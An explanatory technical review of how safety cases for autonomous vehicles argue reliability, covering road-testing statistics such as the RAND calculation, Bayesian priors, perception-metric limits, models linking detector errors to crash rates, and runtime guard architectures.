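# Safety cases for autonomous vehicles: arguing reliability from component metrics, guards and test evidence

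## The claim to be shown and the limits of road testing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s, when developers first had to explain how a system's design and the checks made during its development combine to ensure safety.

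The central claim for an autonomous vehicle, one that drives itself for some or all of a journey, is usually that it will kill or injure people no more often than human drivers do, or less often by some factor. Engineers cannot work out this rate from the design, because vital parts of the vehicle rely on machine learning. For example, software that picks out pedestrians in camera images learned to do so from labelled examples, and nobody can write a detailed specification of what every pedestrian looks like. Test driving gives direct evidence about the whole vehicle, but the evidence accumulates slowly because deaths and injuries are rare.

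Some engineers object to attaching a number to the claim, saying that developers should invest in hazard analysis and good design and stop making numbers up. Strigini, who reports this objection in a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, replies that an aim such as improving road safety is already quantitative, so somebody has to check whether the investment is likely to achieve it. Opinions on the target range from parity with the average driver (an average that includes drunk drivers) to a rate 10 or 100 times better. Parity means roughly one death per 100 million miles.

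### A small safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems on behalf of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their notation has three basic elements. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is the factual material that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim.

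One of their examples concerns traffic lights. The claim is that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The evidence is a test on traffic-light images in which the detector reached a recall of at least 0.87, recall being the share of the objects present that a detector finds. To apply this result to the road, the developer must also argue, with separate evidence, that the lights in the test images are representative of those the vehicle will meet.

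A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues review an experiment that provides one. Another detector of the YOLO family had an average precision (a score that penalises both missed lights and false alarms) of 0.85 on German test images, but only 0.51 on American images and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. A developer who tested in one country and deployed in another would therefore have good evidence about the first country but not the second. Logicians call this an undercutting defeater, since it breaks the link between evidence and claim without showing that the claim is false. A driving log in which the detector missed a third of the lights would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim directly. The developer can respond to the undercutting defeater by collecting local images and retraining, or by narrowing the claim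 to the places that the test covered.

Even after its defeaters are answered, a claim about 87% of images is very different from a claim about crashes, because the vehicle sees each light in many successive images, may know from a map where the lights are, and can slow down if an expected light does not appear.

Four published standards and specifications shape what developers of road vehicles put into a safety case. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise them as follows:

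- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, its exposure (how often the relevant situation arises) and its controllability. The rating determines an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development and testing must be.
- ISO 21448 covers risks that arise when nothing has broken but the function itself is inadequate, as when a working camera and its software cannot make out a pedestrian against low sun. It calls for measures in design, in verification and during operation.
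- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both of these for components that use artificial intelligence, with guidance on building convincing safety claims about them.
- UL 4600 provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind the safety claims made for an autonomous vehicle at deployment.

Bloomfield and colleagues classify UL 4600 as an approach that sets high-level objectives without prescribing how to show they are met. The developer must therefore make that argument.

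### Rates, demands and conditions of use

The failure rate per mile is the unknown probability that a mile of driving contains the event of interest, such as a fatal crash. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, model driving as a series of miles, each with the same probability of failure and independent of the others. Strictly, this model fits only a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. They accept it as a first approximation, partly because simple safety subsystems might keep the overall rate steady while the learned software changes.

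A failure rate per mile suits a system that acts all the time better than a subsystem that acts only when something has gone wrong. Engineers measure the second kind by its probability of failure per demand. A demand is one occasion on which a component or safety subsystem must respond correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which is judged by the probability that it fails when the reactor needs it. Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands per mile gives the failure rate per mile. If a vehicle needs emergency braking once in 10,000 miles and the braking monitor fails on one demand in 1,000, the monitor fails to respond to an emergency about once in 10 million miles.

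Neither number means much unless the driving conditions are specified. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use, and it can change while the domain stays the same. Suppose a vehicle causes 1 death per billion miles on motorways and 50 per billion on city streets, both within its domain. An operator who drives 90% of its miles on motorways has an overall rate of 5.9 per billion, well below the human rate of about 10. If the operator instead divides its miles equally between the two, the rate rises to 25.5 per billion, and the vehicle is more than twice as dangerous as a human driver, although the vehicle itself has not changed. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability is a property of a product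 in a particular environment, and that perceived reliability varies considerably from one user to another.

A safety claim also involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance. A vehicle with a known rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles may have its first after 3 million miles or after 400 million. The second is the assessor's uncertainty about the rate itself, which might be one per 100 million miles or one per 10 million. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls the first aleatory and the second epistemic. More test miles reduce the assessor's uncertainty about the rate but don't change the chance of a crash on the next mile, which depends on the vehicle and the road.

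### The RAND calculation

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which calculates how many test miles would be needed to establish the safety claim. Later work on the subject most often uses this calculation as its comparison. The benchmark is the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths. *Driving to Safety* first considers the most favourable outcome, a test with no fatalities.

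If the failure rate per mile is F, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a vehicle no better than the benchmark would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). For so small a rate, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, which leaves

n ≈ ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

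At 95% confidence, the distance is about three divided by the rate. The distance also depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. The same formula gives about 64 million miles at 50% confidence and about 420 million at 99%. The choice of event affects the distance more, since injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths.

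| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failure in the test (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The vehicle's own rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

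The lower rows run to billions of miles because an assessor has to observe failures. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate. In the last row, 80% power means that if a vehicle really is 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of showing it.

The 275 million miles are also a lower bound because they assume that no deaths occur. The figure is chosen so that a vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would complete the distance without a death only one time in 20. A vehicle twice as safe would do so about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. If one death occurs, Kalra and Paddock's general formula for tests with failures raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

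They assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles, and they called such distances impossible to cover before release. That judgement depended on the size of the fleet. A thousand vehicles at the same pace would need about 15 months, and fleets have grown since. But the public still shares the road with the vehicles while the evidence is being collected. Bloomfield and colleagues also require that all the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software, and developers update software often.

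The human benchmark changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen by 2013. The 2013 figure covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall one. Kalra and Paddock chose national totals because they were assessing vehicles able to drive anywhere a human can. A vehicle confined to a narrower operational design domain needs a human figure for the same conditions, and if that figure is lower, the required test distance grows in proportion.

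### Two meanings of confidence

The 95% in the RAND result is a classical confidence level. It means that if the vehicle's failure rate had been worse than the benchmark, the chance of seeing no failures in that many miles would have been at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock point out that once the data are in, the calculated range either contains the true rate or does not, which is why statisticians speak of a confidence level rather than a probability.

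Bayesian confidence in a bound is the probability that the failure rate lies below it. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate is before the test evidence counts. The assessor then reweights each rate by how likely the road results would be if that rate were the true one. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and the share of it below the bound is the Bayesian confidence.

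Classical confidence that a vehicle is safer than human drivers can differ widely from an assessor's probability that it is. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a vehicle's fatality rate is either a tenth of the human rate or marginally above it, and that the vehicle has driven 275 million miles without a death. The chance of this record is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. An assessor who gave the lower rate a 10% probability before the test should now give it 62%, while one who began at 90% should now give it 99%. Classical confidence is 95% for both assessors because it does not depend on what either believed beforehand.

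Zhao and colleagues depart from the RAND method mainly by counting that earlier knowledge. One of them, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, grants that calculations like RAND's are useful for exposing claims that rest on far too few miles, but adds that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions to support some confidence in its safety before operation. The argument seems right, but counting earlier knowledge lets a careless or self-serving prior directly affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which updates from the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor can justify.

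### The older result on very high reliability

The difficulty was well known long before anyone proposed to sell self-driving cars. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as flight controls, for which regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at this very low rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

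They asked what an observer can conclude from a period t₀ of operation without failure. For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so after any failure-free period there is only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure. Such an observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Applied to driving, the formula gives a vehicle type with 275 million fatality-free miles only a 22% chance of completing the next billion miles without a death.

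Prior knowledge changes the result only if it is strong. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the developer can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must then almost fully believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA in the same period, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software.

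Littlewood and Strigini then examined where a strong prior could come from, and found each source weaker than engineers tend to assume. One such source is a good record with a development method. If all ten products built with the method have met their target, and the assessor had no earlier view of the method, the probability that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it will not. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though they judged that the improvement is not dramatic.

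This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on evidence from before road testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on the earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still maintain that some requirements are beyond what anyone can demonstrate before operation, but they reject the reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. What an assessor can credibly claim depends on the particular system and the evidence that people can collect about it, and both change as technology and experience develop. An assessor therefore has to judge a driving target of one death per 100 million miles on the evidence for a particular vehicle.

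### The argument in outline

To try to justify a prior, developers first measure the learned parts of the vehicle. Each score, such as the share of pedestrians a detector finds, is a component metric. They then add guards, which are separate subsystems that check a component or the vehicle and trigger a recovery action such as braking or stopping safely. A guard's coverage is the probability that it detects and averts a hazardous situation, given that one has arisen. Developers use the component metrics, the guards' coverage and how often components and guards fail together to estimate how often a dangerous failure gets past every layer. They base a prior distribution for the failure rate per mile on that estimate and their doubts about it. Updating the prior with the test miles and any failures that occur in them gives a posterior, from which the assessor calculates the probability that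 the rate is below the claimed bound.

Bloomfield and colleagues build this reasoning into their templates, where two branches support the claim that a learned sensor meets its requirements. The first holds evidence from development about whether the algorithm suits the task, the data are adequate, competent people followed a sound training process, and the tools are trustworthy. The second holds evidence from real and simulated trials. A further claim, labelled "combined confidence", has to justify joining the two. Development supplies a prior belief, which the trials then confirm or revise. They sketch the same step for the whole vehicle, where component metrics and guards provide some knowledge of the prior and Bayes' rule updates it using the test miles.

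They call the combining claim "extremely important and technically challenging", and their list of defeaters supports this. It includes the lack of validated models for inferring how reliably a sensor functions, and the possibility that the metrics don't measure safety adequately. It also includes the difficulty of comparing and combining machine-learning metrics, for which the only mitigation they offer is further research. The templates therefore show where the prior belongs in a safety case but provide no method for calculating it from a recall of 0.87.

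## From detector scores to a rate of dangerous failures

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, also note that the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues do not connect the traffic-light detector's recall of 0.87 with a crash rate. To make that connection, a developer has to work out how errors in the boxes drawn on images lead to events on a road. Much of the difficulty is that a detector's mistakes cluster in time.

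### What the scores measure

A detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and attaches a label and a confidence value. Testers compare these boxes with boxes people drew by hand. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap, and testers often accept a box as correct at 0.5 or above.

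Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Both depend on the confidence threshold the developer sets for accepting a box. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision averages this area over object categories and, for the widely used COCO image collection, also over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

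Tracking measures assess how well a tracker follows each object through a video. An object is "mostly tracked" if the tracker follows it for more than 80% of the time it is in view, and "mostly lost" if it does so for less than 20%.

In 2021 the best mean average precision on COCO was 0.588. The best average recall was 0.69, even when the detector could draw 100 boxes per image, and Bloomfield and colleagues judged this at least ten times short of what a vehicle relying on such a detector alone would need. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for three public detection systems on two collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. For cars, BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar (laser distance measurement), had a precision of 0.86 on both collections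 and a recall of 0.60 on nuScenes and 0.56 on Argoverse 2. For trucks, its recall was only 0.43 and 0.30. These scores are not comparable with the older ones, because the detector had to place each object in three dimensions. An operator's own system may do much better than a public research model.

### Why a score is not a failure rate

Recall is calculated frame by frame, where a frame is one image and the detector's output for it, so a car that stays in view for 100 frames counts 100 times. A recall of 0.87 could therefore mean that the detector misses each car in 13% of the frames it appears in, or that it never detects 13% of the cars. The second detector is far more dangerous, although both have the same recall.

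The scores also give every object the same weight. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Intersection over union can likewise give the same score to errors that are not equally dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a box 41% too large in both dimensions scores 0.5, as does a correctly sized box displaced by 18% in each. The oversized box only makes the vehicle more cautious, but the displaced box can leave out part of a pedestrian.

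Finally, a score depends on the test set and the testers' choices as much as on the detector. The traffic-light detector, for example, did well on German images and poorly on American ones. Kaul and colleagues chose to match a detection to a car only if their centres lay within 2 metres of each other, so a car placed 2.1 metres out of position counts as a miss, though a real vehicle might cope with the error.

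### From frames to demands

Turning a score into a failure rate takes four steps, each with its own unit:

1. **Frame.** The detector either finds the object in one image or misses it.
2. **Object.** The detector has many frames in which to find the same object, and fails if it doesn't find it in time.
3. **Demand.** Only some objects require a response. A red light ahead is a demand, while a parked car well outside the vehicle's path is not.
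4. **Dangerous failure.** A missed demand does harm only in some circumstances, such as when another vehicle is crossing on green.

Suppose that a vehicle has ten frames in which to find a red light before it is too late to stop, and that its detector misses the light in 13% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.13¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. But if one cause, such as low sun behind the light, hides it in all ten frames, the chance of missing the light is simply the chance of that cause, which could be as high as 13%. Intermediate cases depend on how likely one miss is to follow another:

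| Chance of missing the next frame after a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 13% (independent misses) | 0.00000014% |
| 50% | 0.025% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 13% |

Recall is 0.87 in every row. If misses are treated as independent between frames, the calculated probability of missing the light in every frame falls toward zero as the camera's frame rate rises. Twenty frames instead of ten would give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, even though the extra frames show the same light against the same sun.

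If the vehicle meets a red light every two miles and one missed red light in 100 ends in a crash, independent misses would cause about one crash every 145 billion miles. Recall would still be 0.87 if some lasting cause hid 1% of red lights for the whole approach and the detector missed the other 99% independently in about 12% of frames. But the vehicle would then crash once every 20,000 miles, which is about 26 times the human rate for reported crashes of all kinds.

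The limited evidence suggests that misses persist from one image to the next. Bloomfield and colleagues examined trackers on the MOT16 pedestrian benchmark, where one of the best missed pedestrians in about 24% of their appearances and mostly lost 21.9% of the pedestrians. If misses at this rate were independent, almost no pedestrians would have been mostly lost. The researchers conclude that an object missed in one image may well be missed in the following ones, which casts doubt on any gain claimed from looking repeatedly.

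In a more extreme case from the recent driving data, BEVFusion missed a vehicle directly ahead in the ego vehicle's lane for 38 frames of a nuScenes scene, or about 19 seconds. If misses were independent from frame to frame, BEVFusion's overall recall of 0.60 would produce such a run less than once in a million billion attempts. On Argoverse 2, it missed another vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds.

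The reasons are mostly physical. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for virtual testing, lists the object's position relative to the vehicle, its properties, other objects that block the view, and time. For instance, lidar works less well on dark surfaces, and a dark car stays dark from one frame to the next. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, errors caused by rain are unlikely to be consistent, whereas a detector may fail every time on a kind of object that was absent from its training data.

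A developer should therefore measure how long misses last as well as how often they occur. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), more runs avoided a collision when the vehicle detected the car ahead in more frames, but there was no further improvement above about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect throughout. These tests covered only one kind of manoeuvre in a simulator, but they suggest that the usual headline score may be a poor way to compare the safety of good detectors.

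### Which misses are dangerous

Salay and colleagues offer a formal way to connect misses with crashes. They pair a driving situation with the pattern of errors that would make the vehicle do something dangerous in it. For example, a vehicle waiting to turn left across traffic will pull out in front of an oncoming car if it misses that car for long enough. Analysis and experiments have to establish how long that is. A pattern might be "misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames". In simplified form, the crash rate due to misperception is then

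Σ (rate of the situation) × (chance of the error pattern in it) × (chance of a crash given both),

summed over all such pairs. The sum is complete only if the developer has found every dangerous pattern, which the safety case must argue separately. Salay and colleagues also split each error pattern by the conditions that affect perception, such as rain. The split helps with the clustering problem, since misses that share a cause may be nearly independent once the calculation deals with that cause separately.

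A simpler model comes from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision:

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂.

Type 1 errors exaggerate the danger and can cause needless braking, while type 2 errors understate it. Only errors that change the vehicle's safety decision count. When the vehicle is following another car, a type 2 error counts if the true distance is below the required safe distance but the perceived distance is above it. Oboril and colleagues assume that human drivers average one severe accident every 100,000 hours, and they aim for at most one collision in a million hours. From recordings of German motorway traffic, they calculate that perception must make fewer than one relevant error in 100,000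 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour).

Oboril and colleagues assume in their formula that errors and dangerous situations are independent, but bad weather can cause both. Suppose that in clear weather, 90% of driving time, a vehicle makes one relevant error per 100,000 hours and is in a dangerous situation 5% of the time. In heavy rain, the other 10%, it makes one relevant error per 1,000 hours and is in a dangerous situation 30% of the time. Multiplying the average error rate by the average share of time in danger gives one collision every 122,000 hours, but calculating each weather condition separately and adding the results gives one every 33,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues partly allow for this by splitting the calculation by type of driving and speed range, which works as long as the split captures the shared cause.

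There is no agreement on the target either. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites an argument that the public will accept autonomous vehicles only if safety-critical failures occur about once in a billion hours. The failure rates of perception, planning and actuation add up, so their total would have to stay within that limit.

### Scores weighted by danger

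Several recent metrics include the danger of an error in the score. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only objects in plain view that matter to the vehicle's planned motion. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together and accounts for how severe a collision would be, treating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users separately. The paper states explicitly that such a metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

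Kaul and colleagues ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid the object it missed. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary car 30 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, needs 4.4 m/s². They count a miss as critical from 4 m/s². Across detectors and datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds, so raw error counts greatly overstate the danger.

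The number of critical misses depends heavily on the check used to decide which objects the vehicle could hit. Kaul and colleagues first used a deliberately cautious check that allows for any plausible manoeuvre but ignores lanes. It produced 2,946 critical misses on nuScenes, and about 90% of those involving cars were outside the vehicle's path. A tighter check, which assumes that everyone continues as predicted, left 47. Neither number is a rate of dangerous failures, and Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures to investigate, not for certification.

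Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, test whether such scores are related to crashes. Their metric gives a higher score when the detector's box covers the whole object as seen from the vehicle and does not place it farther away than it is. In simulated driving, the correlation with collision rate had a magnitude of 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for a combination of their metric and the standard nuScenes score.

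The choice of metric can change a developer's decision. Liao and colleagues retrained a driving system, SparseDrive, to give more weight to the near side of each object. The collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who chose by the standard score would have kept the more dangerous version. In another test, they added roadside sensors to a vehicle's lidar, which raised its mean average precision from 57.0 to 67.5. A safety-weighted version of the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away.

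A correlation can rank detectors but does not supply a crash rate. Liao and colleagues try to derive one for an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year. They multiply an improvement of 7.5 points in the safety-weighted score by an assumed correlation of 0.8 and by the ratio of the standard deviation of collisions to that of scores. The result is 2.81 fewer collisions a year, a cut of 51%. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and one seems to be wrong. For the standard deviation of collisions they use the square root of the yearly count, which describes chance variation from year to year and is unrelated to differences between detectors. If collisions are counted over ten years instead, the same calculation gives a cut of only 16%. For an intersection with fewer than 1.44 collisions a year, the yearly calculation predicts a negative number of collisions.

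### Four layers of evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues sort the evidence into four layers by where it comes from: generic data, the development environment, simulation and the real environment. Tests on generic datasets such as COCO show that an algorithm is of good quality and fast enough, but these datasets are unlikely to represent the roads where a particular vehicle will drive. Development data are more representative because they concern the actual task. Simulation can produce accident sequences without risk to anyone, though its images may be unrealistic, with blocky shapes or pedestrians who move too fast. Tests on real roads use real inputs, including unexpected ones, but they are hard to repeat, and failures are often difficult to trace to their source.

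They give examples of claims that a developer might base on such evidence, and describe them as rather speculative:

| Evidence | Example claim | What the claim still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 processes at least 20 frames per second on COCO, with a mean average precision of at least 0.5 | The detector can find and classify relevant objects at 20 images per second on representative hardware | Any link to the vehicle's own roads |
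| On traffic-light images, recall is at least 0.87 and precision at least 0.85 | The detector identifies lights in 87% of the images that contain them | Evidence on how misses cluster |
| Over 20 frames, a tracker mostly tracks 41% of pedestrians and mostly loses 19% | The system identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least a second | A requirement to follow them for more than a fifth of the time |
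| A system finds every red light in its test within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of 80 metres or more | The vehicle detects all red lights from beyond its stopping distance | A speed limit, and enough lights to support "all" |
| Human drivers or the system itself ended autonomous driving 110 times in 1.4 million miles | The vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence | A way to tell which of these events would have been crashes |

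The red-light claim comes closest to a demand, because it concerns whole lights and the distance at which the vehicle must react. It also shows how extra information can raise a score. When researchers combined YOLOv3 with satellite positioning and a map of traffic lights, the system recognised 96% of the red lights within 100 metres. Most of its remaining errors were missed lights rather than red lights mistaken for green, and they occurred mainly at long range, where the vehicle still has time to react.

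The last claim concerns the right quantity but is far too weak. It in effect counts every disengagement (the industry's term for such a handover) as a crash. The resulting bound is more than 40 times the rate of about 2 crashes per million miles that Bloomfield and colleagues give for conventional vehicles. Google's simulations suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision, but dividing the bound by five still leaves about 18 crashes per million miles.

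In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a hierarchy of models to carry confidence from one layer to the next, but they did not have one.

### The cell model of Dong and colleagues

The most explicit calculation for a learned component comes from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They present it partly as a source of the prior knowledge that the Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues requires. The quantity they estimate is the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input, when inputs arrive as they do in actual use. An ordinary test score depends on whichever images the testers chose, so the model weights each part of the input space by the operational profile:

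λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

The input space has m small regions, or cells. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell.

A simplified example with three driving conditions in place of cells shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of daytime images, 1% of night images and 50% of images with low sun, and these conditions make up 80%, 19% and 1% of its use. Then λ is 0.0008 + 0.0019 + 0.005, or 0.77%, and low sun accounts for almost two thirds of it.

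The actual cells are much smaller, and the estimate takes four steps:

1. **Divide the input space.** In the image collections that earlier researchers examined, images of different classes always differ by some minimum amount. Dong and colleagues estimate this distance from the data and make the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should share one true label.
2. **Weight the cells.** They fit a smooth probability distribution to the collected data and read off the probability of each cell.
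3. **Test each cell.** They draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the classifier mislabels. The true label comes from any labelled data in the cell. If there are none, they take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. If the labels in a cell conflict, they assume that the classifier is always wrong there.
4. **Add up.** They sum the products and combine the uncertainty in both sets of estimates into a variance V. An upper bound with 97.5% confidence is λ + 1.96√V.

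They demonstrate the method on a small problem that Siemens set, in which a classifier labels points in a square. With 250 × 250 cells, the estimate of λ is 0.489%, and the published upper bound is 0.490%. The bound matches the formula only if the figure listed as the variance, 0.000004, is really the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The classifier's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. If the data represent actual use, as Dong and colleagues assume, the two numbers measure the same thing and should be close. The majority vote may explain some of the difference. If the classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the vote treats the wrong label as the truth, and the classifier appears almost perfect there. The regions where the classifier does very badly matter most for safety, and Dong and colleagues recognise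 that the majority vote fails in them. They suggest paying people to label such cells.

### What changes with images

A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells, too many to test. Dong and colleagues therefore make several compromises. They use a second neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the operational profile in this compressed space. They then convert points back into images, add small random changes to create a cell around each, and test a sample of cells. They leave the uncertainty in the profile and in the individual cell tests out of the calculation, assuming that sampling is the main source of error.

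They tried this on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). On each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to mislead it.

| Classifier | Error on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
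| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For digits, the estimates are 50 to 120 times lower than the test error. For photographs, the estimate is nearly four times higher than the test error with ordinary training and lower than it with adversarial training, so the two measures disagree about which classifier is better. Dong and colleagues consider their estimate more informative because it covers variations around each image that a test set leaves out. It may be more informative about robustness, but λ is hard to accept as the probability of an error on the next real image. The cells contain images reconstructed by a network and altered by random noise, and Dong and colleagues assume that every image within a cell is equally likely. A camera on a road produces different variations, such as glare, dirt and motion blur.

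The case studies are inconclusive. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle used YOLOv3 to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and adversarial training reduced the estimated error rate. In another, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and its average precision for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues report that such training can make the classifier less reliable overall. A third study used a hospital decision tool with 11 inputs, and the estimate matched the result of 100,000 random samples. This is encouraging for small problems, although sampling is an alternative for those anyway. Each of the underwater vehicle's images contains 196,608 numbers, far more than the hospital tool's 11 inputs.

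Dong and colleagues acknowledge several remaining difficulties: learning the operational profile from sparse data, finding true labels, knowing how inputs vary within a cell, and testing enough cells. They expect these problems to be easier to solve for self-driving cars, because developers have recordings from millions of miles of driving. They doubt that any equally rigorous model makes weaker assumptions.

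Even an exact value of λ would describe only single images. Its definition treats successive inputs as independent, and it covers only classification, not whether the vehicle locates an object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it. Dong and colleagues connect λ to accidents with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine into a system failure. In the underwater example, one branch leads from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance from it. A road vehicle would need a similar tree, but its lowest-level input would have to be the probability of missing an object throughout the vehicle's approach to it, which λ does not provide.

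## What guards check and what they do

A guard can be much simpler than the component it protects because it only has to recognise trouble early enough for a recovery action to work, not drive the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues point to similar arrangements in nuclear power plants and on financial exchanges, where separate processes limit extreme price movements.

### Driver, checker and fallback

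A common architecture has three channels. The main channel uses data from cameras, lidar, radar and maps to work out what is around the vehicle, then proposes a path or command. The checker is a guard that either allows each proposal or intervenes. When it intervenes, the fallback channel takes over and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a safe stop on the road shoulder.

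In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the checker predicts the vehicle's state over the next few steps. The vehicle executes the proposed command if every predicted state is acceptable, and the fallback command otherwise. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, an industry working group compared architectures for highly automated driving, and the designs it found most suitable all combined a driver, a checker and a fallback. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths the company's learned model generates.

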